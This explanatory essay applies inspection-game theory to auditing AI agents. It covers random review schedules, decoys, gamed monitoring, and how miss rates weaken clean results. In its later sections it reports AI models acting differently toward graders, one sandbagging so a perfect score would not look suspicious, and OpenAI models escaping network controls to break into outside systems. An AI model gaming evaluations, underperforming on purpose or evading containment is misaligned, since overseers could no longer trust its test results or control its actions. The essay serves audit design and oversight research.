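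Inspectors who overlook breaches need to visit more often. If they miss half of all breaches, they have to visit A every period and B in 57% of periods, an average of 1.57 inspections per period. Some inspectors may also lack the expertise or authority to check certain targets, a limit that *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) allows for. If the only person qualified to inspect A is available 40% of the time, A stays open to breaches however much time the other inspectors have.

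### Committing to a random rule

An inspector who deters every breach will never find one, and may start to doubt that inspections are worth paying for. If the company expects the inspector to stop inspecting, it will start cheating again.

Without a binding commitment, both sides act at random in equilibrium. Suppose an inspection costs the inspector 1 and catching a breach is worth 20 to them. Inspecting is worthwhile only if the chance of a breach is at least 5%, and in equilibrium the company breaches exactly that often. Raising the penalty at site A from 10 to 30 would cut the inspection rate from 50% to 25%, but the company would still breach 5% of the time. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) links this "paradox of penalties" to the oversight of AI systems. It also cites laboratory experiments where higher penalties reduced inspection, but offenders responded to them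 more than the theory predicts.

The inspector can do better by announcing the probabilities and keeping to them even when no visit finds a violation. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir call this *leadership* in *Inspection games* (2002). *Audit Games* (2013) applies the idea to many targets. The defender commits to a probability of auditing each target, and the adversary then picks the most attractive one.

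With commitment, a higher penalty does save inspections. Raising it from 10 to 30 reduces the inspections needed across the two sites from 0.79 to 0.37. But Solan and Zhao (2017) note in *Optimal Dynamic Inspection* that the law often caps fines, and that large fines do serious damage when inspectors punish innocent parties by mistake.

A fixed budget can also weaken the commitment. In von Stengel's model, the inspectee complies with a committed inspector only while inspections remain. If a company knows that it will receive three inspections a year and the third comes in June, it can cheat for the rest of the year without being caught. The inspector could instead decide each month separately, with a 25% chance of a visit. This still averages three inspections a year, and the company never knows that a month is safe, but the inspector will need more than three in about a third of years.

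### When adapting strengthens deterrence

Solan and Zhao studied an inspector who can visit only one of two firms in each period. A firm gains 1 from an undetected breach and loses 0.7 if caught, so deterring both firms would require a 59% chance of visiting each. One inspection per period isn't enough for that if the firms care only about the present.

If firms also care about the future, the inspector can make later inspections depend on earlier results. A firm caught cheating is inspected in every later period, while a firm that passes can earn leniency. Suppose each period counts 90% as much to the firm as the one before. A firm with a 50% chance of inspection will then comply if the future leniency it earns by passing is worth at least a third of what it would gain from an undetected breach.

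The best scheme of this kind held the discounted number of violations to 0.36, compared with about 7.5 under an earlier scheme that assigned firms to one of three fixed levels of scrutiny. However, its leniency consists of periods when the inspector deliberately lets a firm cheat. That might be acceptable for small violations of a pollution limit, but it would be a poor way to supervise an agent that could delete a production database.

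Adapting doesn't always help. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, consider a benefits agency that pays only people with few assets and can check only some claims. Under the paper's assumptions, the agency does no better by setting its audit probabilities after seeing the whole batch of claims than by fixing them in advance. One assumption is that no single applicant can affect the overall pattern of claims, so nobody's own report changes the audit rule. Solan and Zhao's firms, by contrast, affect their own future inspections every time they comply or cheat.

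### Manipulated risk scores

An audited party can also keep breaking the rules but make the breaches look safe. Suppose the risk score for the agent's payments rises with the amount and is higher for new recipients. An agent or operator who knows this can split a $12,000 payment into three of $4,000, or send a new supplier $1 first so the supplier no longer counts as new.

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) calculates how much checking prevents this kind of faking. In its example, being accepted for something like a loan is worth 1 to an applicant and getting caught faking is worth −1, a difference of 2. To qualify, the applicant can either earn a credential, which costs 0.6, or overstate their assets, which costs 0.2.

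If the lender detects 5% of false asset claims, the risk adds 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 to the cost of faking, bringing it to 0.3, which is still cheaper than earning the credential. At a detection rate of 40%, faking costs 1.0 and the applicant earns the credential instead. The break-even rate is 20%. Without any checks, the lender might have to ignore the asset figure, even though it is informative when applicants are honest. An auditor whose risk score uses easily faked features should therefore spend part of the budget verifying them.

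Checks sometimes accuse honest people, so once there are enough checks to deter faking, more of them only add false accusations. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also found that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and few checks, while a planner who counts that harm prefers lighter penalties and more checks.

A minimum review probability limits how far a party can lower its chance of review by manipulating the score. But a minimum that is high enough for measurement may be far too low for deterrence. At the 0.25% minimum used earlier for the agent's log, a breach is unattractive only if the loss from getting caught is at least about 400 times the gain.

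### Decoys

The audited party can also do the opposite and make harmless items look suspicious so that they use up the budget. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020) shows that, in its model, the best policy is to review every suspicious report at the same rate, equal to the budget divided by the number of suspicious reports. Adding suspicious reports therefore lowers the rate for all of them.

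Suppose an auditor has ten reviews for 30 suspicious transactions, a review rate of 33%. This is enough to deter breaches like those at site B, which takes a rate of 29%. If the company adds 20 harmless transactions that look equally suspicious, the rate falls to 20%, and the company's expected gain from each breach becomes 1.2.

The auditor could fix the review rate instead of the number of reviews. Keeping the rate at 29% would mean reviewing 15 of the 50 transactions. If the company had to pay for the extra five reviews, decoys would cost it money and gain it nothing. If the budget is fixed, the auditor can reserve part of it for items outside the suspicious group, so that decoys can't use up all of it.

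### What secrecy adds

The random draw has to stay secret until it is too late for the audited party to react, but the probabilities don't need to be secret. In the two-site example, the company can know that its chances of inspection are 0.5 and 0.29 and still have nothing to gain from a breach.

Hiding the probabilities as well may deter more breaches for a while. If the company believes that site B has a 30% chance of inspection in each period when the true figure is 10%, it will comply. But it can count the visits. After 50 periods it would expect about 15 visits and would have seen about five. If the rate were really 30%, the chance of seeing so few would be less than 0.1%. A former employee or a leaked plan could reveal the true rate much sooner.

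The auditor also can't observe what the company believes, so it can't calculate how much deterrence secrecy provides. It is safer to choose review probabilities that would deter the company even if everyone knew them, and to treat any extra deterrence from secrecy as a bonus.

Announcing where the reviews will be is sometimes better than keeping them unpredictable. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares school exams with deterring drivers from speeding. He argues that schools should announce exactly what the test requires for students who find learning hard, because incentives need to be concentrated when compliance is hard.

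The same reasoning applies when an inspector has too few inspections to deter every site. Suppose there are ten sites like B and one inspection per period. If the inspector chooses at random among all ten, each has a 10% chance of a visit, and all ten breach. If the inspector announces that the visit will be to one of three named sites, each of those has a 33% chance and complies, so only seven breach. With three inspections per period, an even spread gives every site a 30% chance and deters all ten. Naming three sites would then be worse, because the other seven could breach without risking a visit.

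Announcing the tested areas therefore suits an auditor who wants some compliance now and doesn't have the budget for more. It is a bad way to test a claim about the whole system, because the audited party has the least reason to comply in the untested areas.

### A simulation of a party that knows the schedule

In *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulated a firm that reports a fairness measure to a regulator in each of 12 rounds, which represent six years of half-yearly reports under the European Union's Digital Services Act. When the regulator audits a round, it learns the true figure and flags the report if the reported figure differs from it by more than sampling error could explain. For a figure near 50%, the threshold is 3.1 percentage points if the firm reports on 1,000 people and 9.8 points if it reports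 on 100.

The firm could use five strategies:

- **Delay:** report the figure from two rounds earlier.
- **Drift:** add five points to the true figure in every round.
- **Cherry-pick:** make five noisy estimates and report the highest.
- **Attrition:** when the true figure is below 40%, cut the sample from 1,000 people to 100 and add five points.
- **Off-audit drift:** report honestly in audited rounds and add five points in all others.

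The regulator had five policies. It could audit once, audit every third round, or audit four rounds chosen at random. It could also audit every third round and reject any sample under 500, or audit every fourth round until it found a gap above four points and then audit every round. The table shows the average number of rounds before the regulator detected the strategy, where 12 means it never did.

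| Strategy | One audit | Every third round | Four random rounds | Every third, with minimum sample | Escalating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 10.1 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| Drift | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Cherry-pick | 5.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Attrition | 12 | 12 | 12 | 2.0 | 12 |
| Off-audit drift | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The attrition figures come from a separate set of runs where the true figure started at 30%, so that the firm used the small sample in every round. The smaller sample widened the margin of error enough to hide the five-point gap. Only the minimum sample size rule caught it, and in practice that rule would also flag small, honest firms.

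No policy detected the firm that was honest only in audited rounds. The four "random" rounds didn't help because the firm could see the schedule from the start. The escalating policy, the only adaptive one, did worse than auditing every third round. It adds audits only after a suspicious result, and none came, so it made two audits instead of four. Burnat and Davidson measure the resulting harm by multiplying the gap by the number of people in each unaudited report. The total was 500 under the escalating policy and 400 under the policy of auditing every third round. Against simple drift, the escalating policy had cut the harm from 400 to 200.

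These results depend on what the firm knows. Burnat and Davidson distinguish three information regimes:

1. The schedule is fixed and public.
2. The policy is public, but the regulator draws the actual rounds in private.
3. Both the policy and the schedule are secret, and the schedule can adapt.

They simulated only the first case, which is the worst for the regulator. In the second, they expect that the firm could no longer be sure of being honest whenever it is audited. If the regulator privately drew four of the 12 rounds, a firm that exaggerated in one round would have a 33% chance of being audited in that round. If it exaggerated in eight, as it did when the regulator audited every third round, it would have a 99.8% chance of being audited in at least one of them. Most of the protection therefore comes from keeping the draw private, even if the policy is public.

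These results all come from simulation. Burnat and Davidson chose the parameters to resemble published audits of content moderation, but didn't use firms' actual records. The five strategies are also fixed scripts, whereas a real firm could change its approach after getting caught.

### Air pollution on unmonitored days

Field evidence suggests that parties respond to published schedules. Under the Clean Air Act, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) checks whether counties meet limits on fine particles in the air. To save money, it lets many monitoring sites measure only every sixth day, and it publishes the dates a year ahead. A random schedule would cost more to administer.

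Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings to measure particle pollution on the other five days. Across 1,193 sites from 2001 to 2013, it was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones. The gap was over 7% when the county's readings in the previous month had exceeded the annual limit, and close to zero when they had been well below it.

Several comparisons support the view that this was a response to monitoring. There was no gap around sites that measured pollution every day, or around monitors that followed the six-day schedule but measured pollutants without a legal limit. When a site closed, the gap there disappeared because pollution rose on the days that had been monitored. This suggests that someone had been holding pollution down on those days, rather than shifting it to others.

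Local governments may have contributed to the gap. They can issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and use less energy, and Zou found them 10% more likely to do so on monitored days. The increase amounts to only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, so it probably explains only part of the gap.

A 1.6% difference is small, but the response was largest where the monitoring result mattered most. The annual limit was 15 micrograms per cubic metre. If a county's true average were 16 and its monitored days averaged 7% below that, the monitor would record about 14.9 and the county would pass.

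At sites with measurements every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and not statistically significant. Doubling the frequency may therefore remove most of the problem, although Zou found signs of gaming at some of these sites too. Daily monitoring cost about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for every sixth day. Drawing the days at random and keeping them secret might be cheaper, but it would work only if local officials had no advance notice and no control over the equipment. That control can be a problem in itself. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) reported evidence of strategic shutdowns of pollution monitors.

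### Volkswagen's emissions software

Zou compares this pattern with the Volkswagen scandal, which became public in 2015. Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that recognised official emissions tests. The cars ran their full emissions controls during the tests and polluted far more on the road.

A surprise test date would not have solved this problem, because the software could detect the test from how it differed from ordinary driving. Laboratory tests of randomly chosen cars could have given a regulator a precise estimate of emissions in the laboratory, but not on the road. Testing cars on the road removes the difference that the software relied on.

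### AI models that recognise tests

AI evaluators face a similar problem if a model can tell a test from real use, or behaves according to what it thinks will earn a good score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tests the second possibility. The paper is by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, who work mainly at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation.

Researchers took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in its reinforcement learning and trained two copies of each on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set of documents, the *grader* (the automated process that scores a model's work during training) rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. Each copy then received a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to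 a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. In 14 coding evaluations that used harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the model also sided with the grader more often as training progressed. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed much less.

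The experiment doesn't show that the released o3 behaves this way, because the versions tested came from a training run without safety training. Højmark and colleagues also limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested. They changed what the models believed about the grader's preferences, not whether the models thought anyone was watching, so the results don't measure how much worse a model behaves when it expects no review.

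Højmark and colleagues review more direct evidence, from 2025 and 2026, on whether models notice tests and graders. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity showed signs that it was aware of a grader, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. An auditor who read only the reasoning would have missed those cases. A Claude Mythos model gained access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Some models also recognised the reward-seeking evaluations as tests. GPT-5.5, for example, treated the conflict between user and grader as a test and then chose the code style that users preferred. Højmark and colleagues picked these last transcripts by hand, so the transcripts show that such reasoning occurs but not how often.

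A model may notice a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. Noticing isn't misconduct, and the audit is misleading only if the model's behaviour changes. An auditor can check for this by comparing test results with a random sample from the log of real use. If the agent passes all 299 test tasks but breaks the rules in 3% of similar real ones, chance is a poor explanation, because an agent with a 3% failure rate would pass 299 independent tasks only about once in 9,000 attempts. The auditor would still have to check that the test tasks weren't easier.

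## Judging whether a finished audit supports the claim

Customers, insurers and regulators who rely on an audit usually see only the auditor's report. A report of 500 reviews with no failures could support a strong claim, a weak one or none, depending on how the auditor chose the 500 items and how many failures the reviewers would have recognised.

### What an audit report must disclose

| What to disclose | What a reader can't conclude without it |
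|---|---|
| The claim, as the auditor worded it before the first review | That the audit tested this claim. The auditor may have chosen it afterwards to fit the results |
| The pool of items | That the result covers the whole system. Actions missing from the log had no chance of review |
| The allocation rule and every change to it | That a clean result reflects the system, not just where the auditor looked |
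| The review probabilities | Any failure rate for the pool as a whole |
| The stopping rule | That the stated error rate is correct |
| Abandoned searches | That the published result is typical of what the auditor found |
| Who knew the rule beforehand | That the system behaves the same way when it expects no review |

These gaps matter most when an audit finds nothing. A clean result means little to a reader who doesn't know where the auditor looked.

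Abandoned searches are probably the easiest item to leave out. Suppose exactly 1% of an agent's actions break the rules, and its operator commissions five audits of 299 random actions each. Each audit has a 5% chance of finding no violations, but there is a 23% chance that at least one of the five finds none. The operator could publish that audit and leave out the others.

Auditors who work inside a company may also have to keep some of their evidence confidential. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would spend four months at OpenAI, investigating whether models try to subvert the company's control over them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms:

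- OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.
- Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions, and which questions it couldn't assess.
- Apollo may publish what employees told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that.

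These terms let a reader see where evidence is missing, though not what it would have shown.

The pool of items is already in dispute. Apollo set out to test four claims, including that models haven't attempted subversion during internal use. In December 2026, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). If Meinke is right, a clean result would support a claim about that part of training but not about internal use. The previous month, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

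### An example with 500 clean reviews

Suppose an auditor reports on another month of the payment agent's log, which again contains 5,000 payments and deletions among 100,000 actions. The auditor reviewed 450 randomly chosen payments and deletions, and 50 actions drawn at random from the whole log. None broke the rules. Assume for now that the reviewers recognise every failure.

| Claim | Does the audit support it? | Reason |
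|---|---|---|
| Under 1% of all actions fail | No | The 50 random reviews give an upper limit of 5.8%. At a true rate of 1%, they would find nothing 61% of the time |
| Under 6% of all actions fail | Yes | The same limit of 5.8% |
| Under 1% of payments and deletions fail | Yes | 450 clean reviews give an upper limit of 0.7% |
| At most 1% fail in every group of 5% or more | No | A group of 5,000 routine actions would have received only two or three reviews |
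| No unauthorised deletions | No | A single bad deletion had a 91% chance of escaping review |

The 450 targeted reviews can't lower the 5.8% limit, because all 450 would have been clean even if every failure were among the routine actions. An auditor who ignored how the reviews were allocated and applied the rule of three to all 500 would report a limit of 0.6%, about a tenth of the limit the evidence supports.

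The result for payments and deletions depends on the auditor having sampled that group at random. If the auditor had instead read the 450 with the highest risk scores, the reader would know only that those 450 were clean. Extending the result to the other 4,550 would require trusting the scores.

The auditor could still support the operator's claim by reviewing another 249 actions drawn at random from the whole log. If those were clean too, the total would be 299 clean random reviews. Extending the audit this way doesn't raise the error rate as long as a single failure in any of the random reviews would have ended the attempt.

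### How reviewer error weakens a clean result

Reviewers don't recognise every failure. If a fraction p of actions fail and the reviewer miss rate is m, a random review reveals a failure with probability p(1 − m). A run of n clean reviews therefore limits the true failure rate to about

3 / (n × (1 − m))

| Reviewer miss rate | Upper limit after 300 clean reviews | Clean reviews needed to support "under 1%" |
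|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 299 |
| 10% | 1.1% | 332 |
| 25% | 1.3% | 398 |
| 50% | 2.0% | 598 |
| 80% | 5.0% | 1,497 |

In the example, a miss rate of one half would raise the limit for all actions from 5.8% to about 12%. The limit for payments and deletions would rise from 0.7% to 1.3%, so the audit would no longer support the claim of "under 1%" for them either.

When reviewers miss failures, a fixed budget is better used to read more items once than to read each item twice. Suppose two reviewers each miss half of all failures, independently. If both read the same 300 actions, together they miss a quarter of the failures, and a clean result limits the failure rate to 1.3%. If they split 600 actions between them, a clean result limits it to 1.0%. Double reading does even worse when both reviewers tend to overlook the same things, as two copies of the same AI model probably would.

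### Measuring the miss rate with planted failures

The auditor can measure the miss rate by planting failures whose answers are already known:

1. Take some real actions and alter the records so that they break a rule, for example by removing the approval from a payment.
2. Mix them in with the ordinary items, without telling the reviewers which they are or how many there are.
3. Count the plants that the reviewers miss, separately for each kind of failure.
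4. Leave the plants out of the audit's own results.

Suppose reviewers miss four of 40 planted failures and find no failures in 300 ordinary random items. If the estimated miss rate of 10% were exact, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 1.1%. But with only 40 planted failures, the true miss rate could easily be over 20%. Allowing for chance in both the planted failures and the random reviews raises the limit to about 1.6%.

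The planted failures also have to resemble real ones. Suppose reviewers catch 95% of obvious failures, such as a missing approval, and 20% of subtle ones, such as an approval from someone without the authority to give it. If every planted failure is obvious, the measured miss rate is 5%. If real failures are half obvious and half subtle, the true miss rate is about 43%, and 300 clean reviews support an upper limit of 1.7% on the failure rate.

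Tired reviewers can cause the same kind of error. If they miss 10% of failures in the first 100 reviews of the day and 40% in the next 200, their average miss rate is 30%. An auditor who put all the planted failures in the first 100 would report a miss rate of 10%. Spreading the plants evenly over the day avoids this.

People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, an effect psychologists have measured in visual searches. In the example, planted failures make up 12% of the items, while real failures may be well under 1%. Reviewers who keep finding plants may stay more alert than they would in an ordinary audit, which would make the measured miss rate too low. The auditor can reduce this effect by spreading the plants over more sessions.

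When an audit finds failures, a second reviewer makes it possible to estimate the first reviewer's miss rate without planting any failures. Suppose the second reviewer independently finds ten real failures in the same set of items, and the first reviewer had found six of them. The first reviewer's estimated miss rate is then about 40%. This is probably an underestimate, because failures that are hard for one reviewer to find are often hard for the other, and the calculation leaves out any that both missed.

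### What published figures show

Developers and researchers more often publish a reviewer's accuracy than its miss rate, but when most items are fine, a reviewer can have high accuracy and still have a very high miss rate. In Choi and colleagues' experiment, for example, Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, and about 19.5% of the answers were wrong. Sonnet 5's miss rate could have been anywhere from zero, if all its mistakes were false alarms, to 82%, if all were failures to spot a wrong answer.

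The miss rate can also vary with the material. The AI judges of web-browsing agents missed far more successes in long records than in short ones, which is a good reason to measure miss rates separately by record length.

OpenAI has run a test that resembles planting. It replayed a small set of internal cases where a model had taken misaligned actions, with a new monitoring system added. The system caught considerably more of the actions than the earlier safeguards had, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be of low severity. Some readers might disagree about one of these, in which the model noticed that a resource was missing, then connected to other running machines and tried to enter some that belonged to other employees, without a good reason. Somebody had already noticed the replayed cases, so they may also be easier to detect than failures nobody has found.

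Knowing that a monitor caught some incidents doesn't tell us its miss rate either. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article, reports that on 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes. A person started checking three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. The incident shows that the monitor can catch such behaviour, but not how many similar cases it missed.

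A planned assessment could provide better evidence. OpenAI has agreed to let METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour, search the company's largest reinforcement learning run for misaligned behaviour, including failures that existing monitors may have missed. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access. If METR records which of its findings the monitors had already flagged, it could calculate the monitors' miss rate for the kinds of failure METR can find.

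### When the system changes after the audit

An audit describes the version of the system that the auditor tested. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing models and the software around them. They want every finding to state its assumptions and to expire automatically when an important one stops being true. For the payment agent, these assumptions might include the model version, the payment limit and the requirement for human approval.

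How long an audit result lasts depends on what the auditor tested. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) rates three kinds of audit by how quickly their assurance decays. Tests of a model's behaviour decay fastest, because both the models and the methods of attacking them keep changing. Audits of the surrounding systems, such as access controls and logging, last longer, and audits of governance, such as who can stop a release, last longest. These ratings are broad and do not come from measured rates of decay. The paper also cites an estimate that major models are released roughly every 110 days, so about three could come out between annual audits.

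An audit of an agent can sometimes still limit the failure rate after an update. Suppose a clean audit has limited the old agent's failure rate to 1%. The operator then gives the updated agent the same month's tasks in a safe copy of its usual systems, and 3,000 of its 100,000 actions differ. The unchanged actions can't contain more failures than before, so even if every changed action (3% of the total) broke the rules, the new rate would be at most 4%.

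The auditor can now concentrate on the 3,000 changed actions. If a random sample of 100 contains no failures, at most about 3% of the changed actions fail, which adds at most about 0.09 percentage points to the overall rate. The new limit is about 1.1%, and it requires 100 more reviews instead of 299. Each of the two limits has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined limit has up to a 10% chance of being wrong. It applies only to the tasks that the operator reran, and next month's tasks may be different.

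Audit results for one version of a model don't necessarily apply to earlier versions either. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI models got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to 日本時事新聞, the main model involved was a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a final version shortly before its release could not have caught this.

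### What current proposals, rules and companies require

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can provide. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. They recommend Level 1, which corresponds to the best current practice, as a baseline for all frontier AI, and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Level 2 requires more non-public information and covers risks across the whole company. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. At Level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

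Auditors would get more access at higher assurance levels, which could include model internals, training processes, records of how the company uses its computing power and interviews with staff. Audit reports would have a standard structure covering the scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The proposal leaves the methods to the auditor, who can also adjust the scope as problems emerge. This permits adaptive auditing, but it means readers can't infer from the assurance level how the auditor sampled. A Level 2 audit with 50 clean random reviews would still support only an upper bound of about 6% on the failure rate. A large random sample would also be weak evidence if the company had removed the worst actions from the log, which is the kind of deception that the higher levels are meant to rule out.

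Internal auditors work for the company but report to its board. They usually have easier access than outsiders, though Gomez and colleagues note concerns about their independence. Under the model the paper describes, a chief audit executive proposes a risk-based plan, instead of one that covers each department in turn, and the board approves it. The board could ask for part of the plan to be chosen at random, to cover areas that the company wrongly considers safe. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to assign responsibility for assurance about how they manage the most serious risks, but lets them decide how to organise the work.

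OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and from staff use to public release. The company also monitors everything its frontier models generate in research and internal use, 日本時事新聞 reports. Because this monitoring doesn't rely on sampling, the main uncertainty is the monitor's miss rate. Random human checks measure this poorly when failures are rare. If people read 299 of a million actions that the monitor passed and find nothing wrong, the million could still include almost 10,000 failures. Planted failures would measure the miss rate much more directly.

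OpenAI's guidelines from September 2026 set out what a safety case for training should contain. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes these requirements:

- Someone outside the team that wrote the case writes a dissenting report, and the training team must respond to it.
- Senior leaders review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run.
- Auditors get enough access to check the case.
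- The company keeps records of agents' activity in training, testing and internal use in a form that nobody can alter.
- If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, a plan to pause all affected training takes effect immediately.

The unalterable records would give an auditor a reliable pool to sample from, and the dissenting report could suggest where to target reviews. The guidelines also call for monitors with high recall, which miss few cases of known kinds of misbehaviour. A reader would need a monitor's measured recall to judge whether it meets that standard, and that figure wouldn't cover unanticipated kinds of misbehaviour.

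The European Commission has the strongest legal powers of the four. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how it can evaluate general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can demand any access that suits the evaluation, including source code, model weights and everything available to the company's employees. It can also appoint outside experts, after considering any contracts they have had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months.

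The articles on access and experts set no sample size, allocation rule or minimum share of random reviews. But two of the Commission's powers affect sampling. It can specify how quickly the model must respond and how many requests it must handle, which helps determine how many tests the evaluators can run. It can also make the provider switch off any logging that tracks the evaluators' access, so that the provider can't learn from its logs which cases they are testing.

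The regulation also lets the Commission reopen a closed case if it relied on incomplete or misleading information, or if the risks from the model have changed significantly. The Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious harm and initial evidence of a violation.
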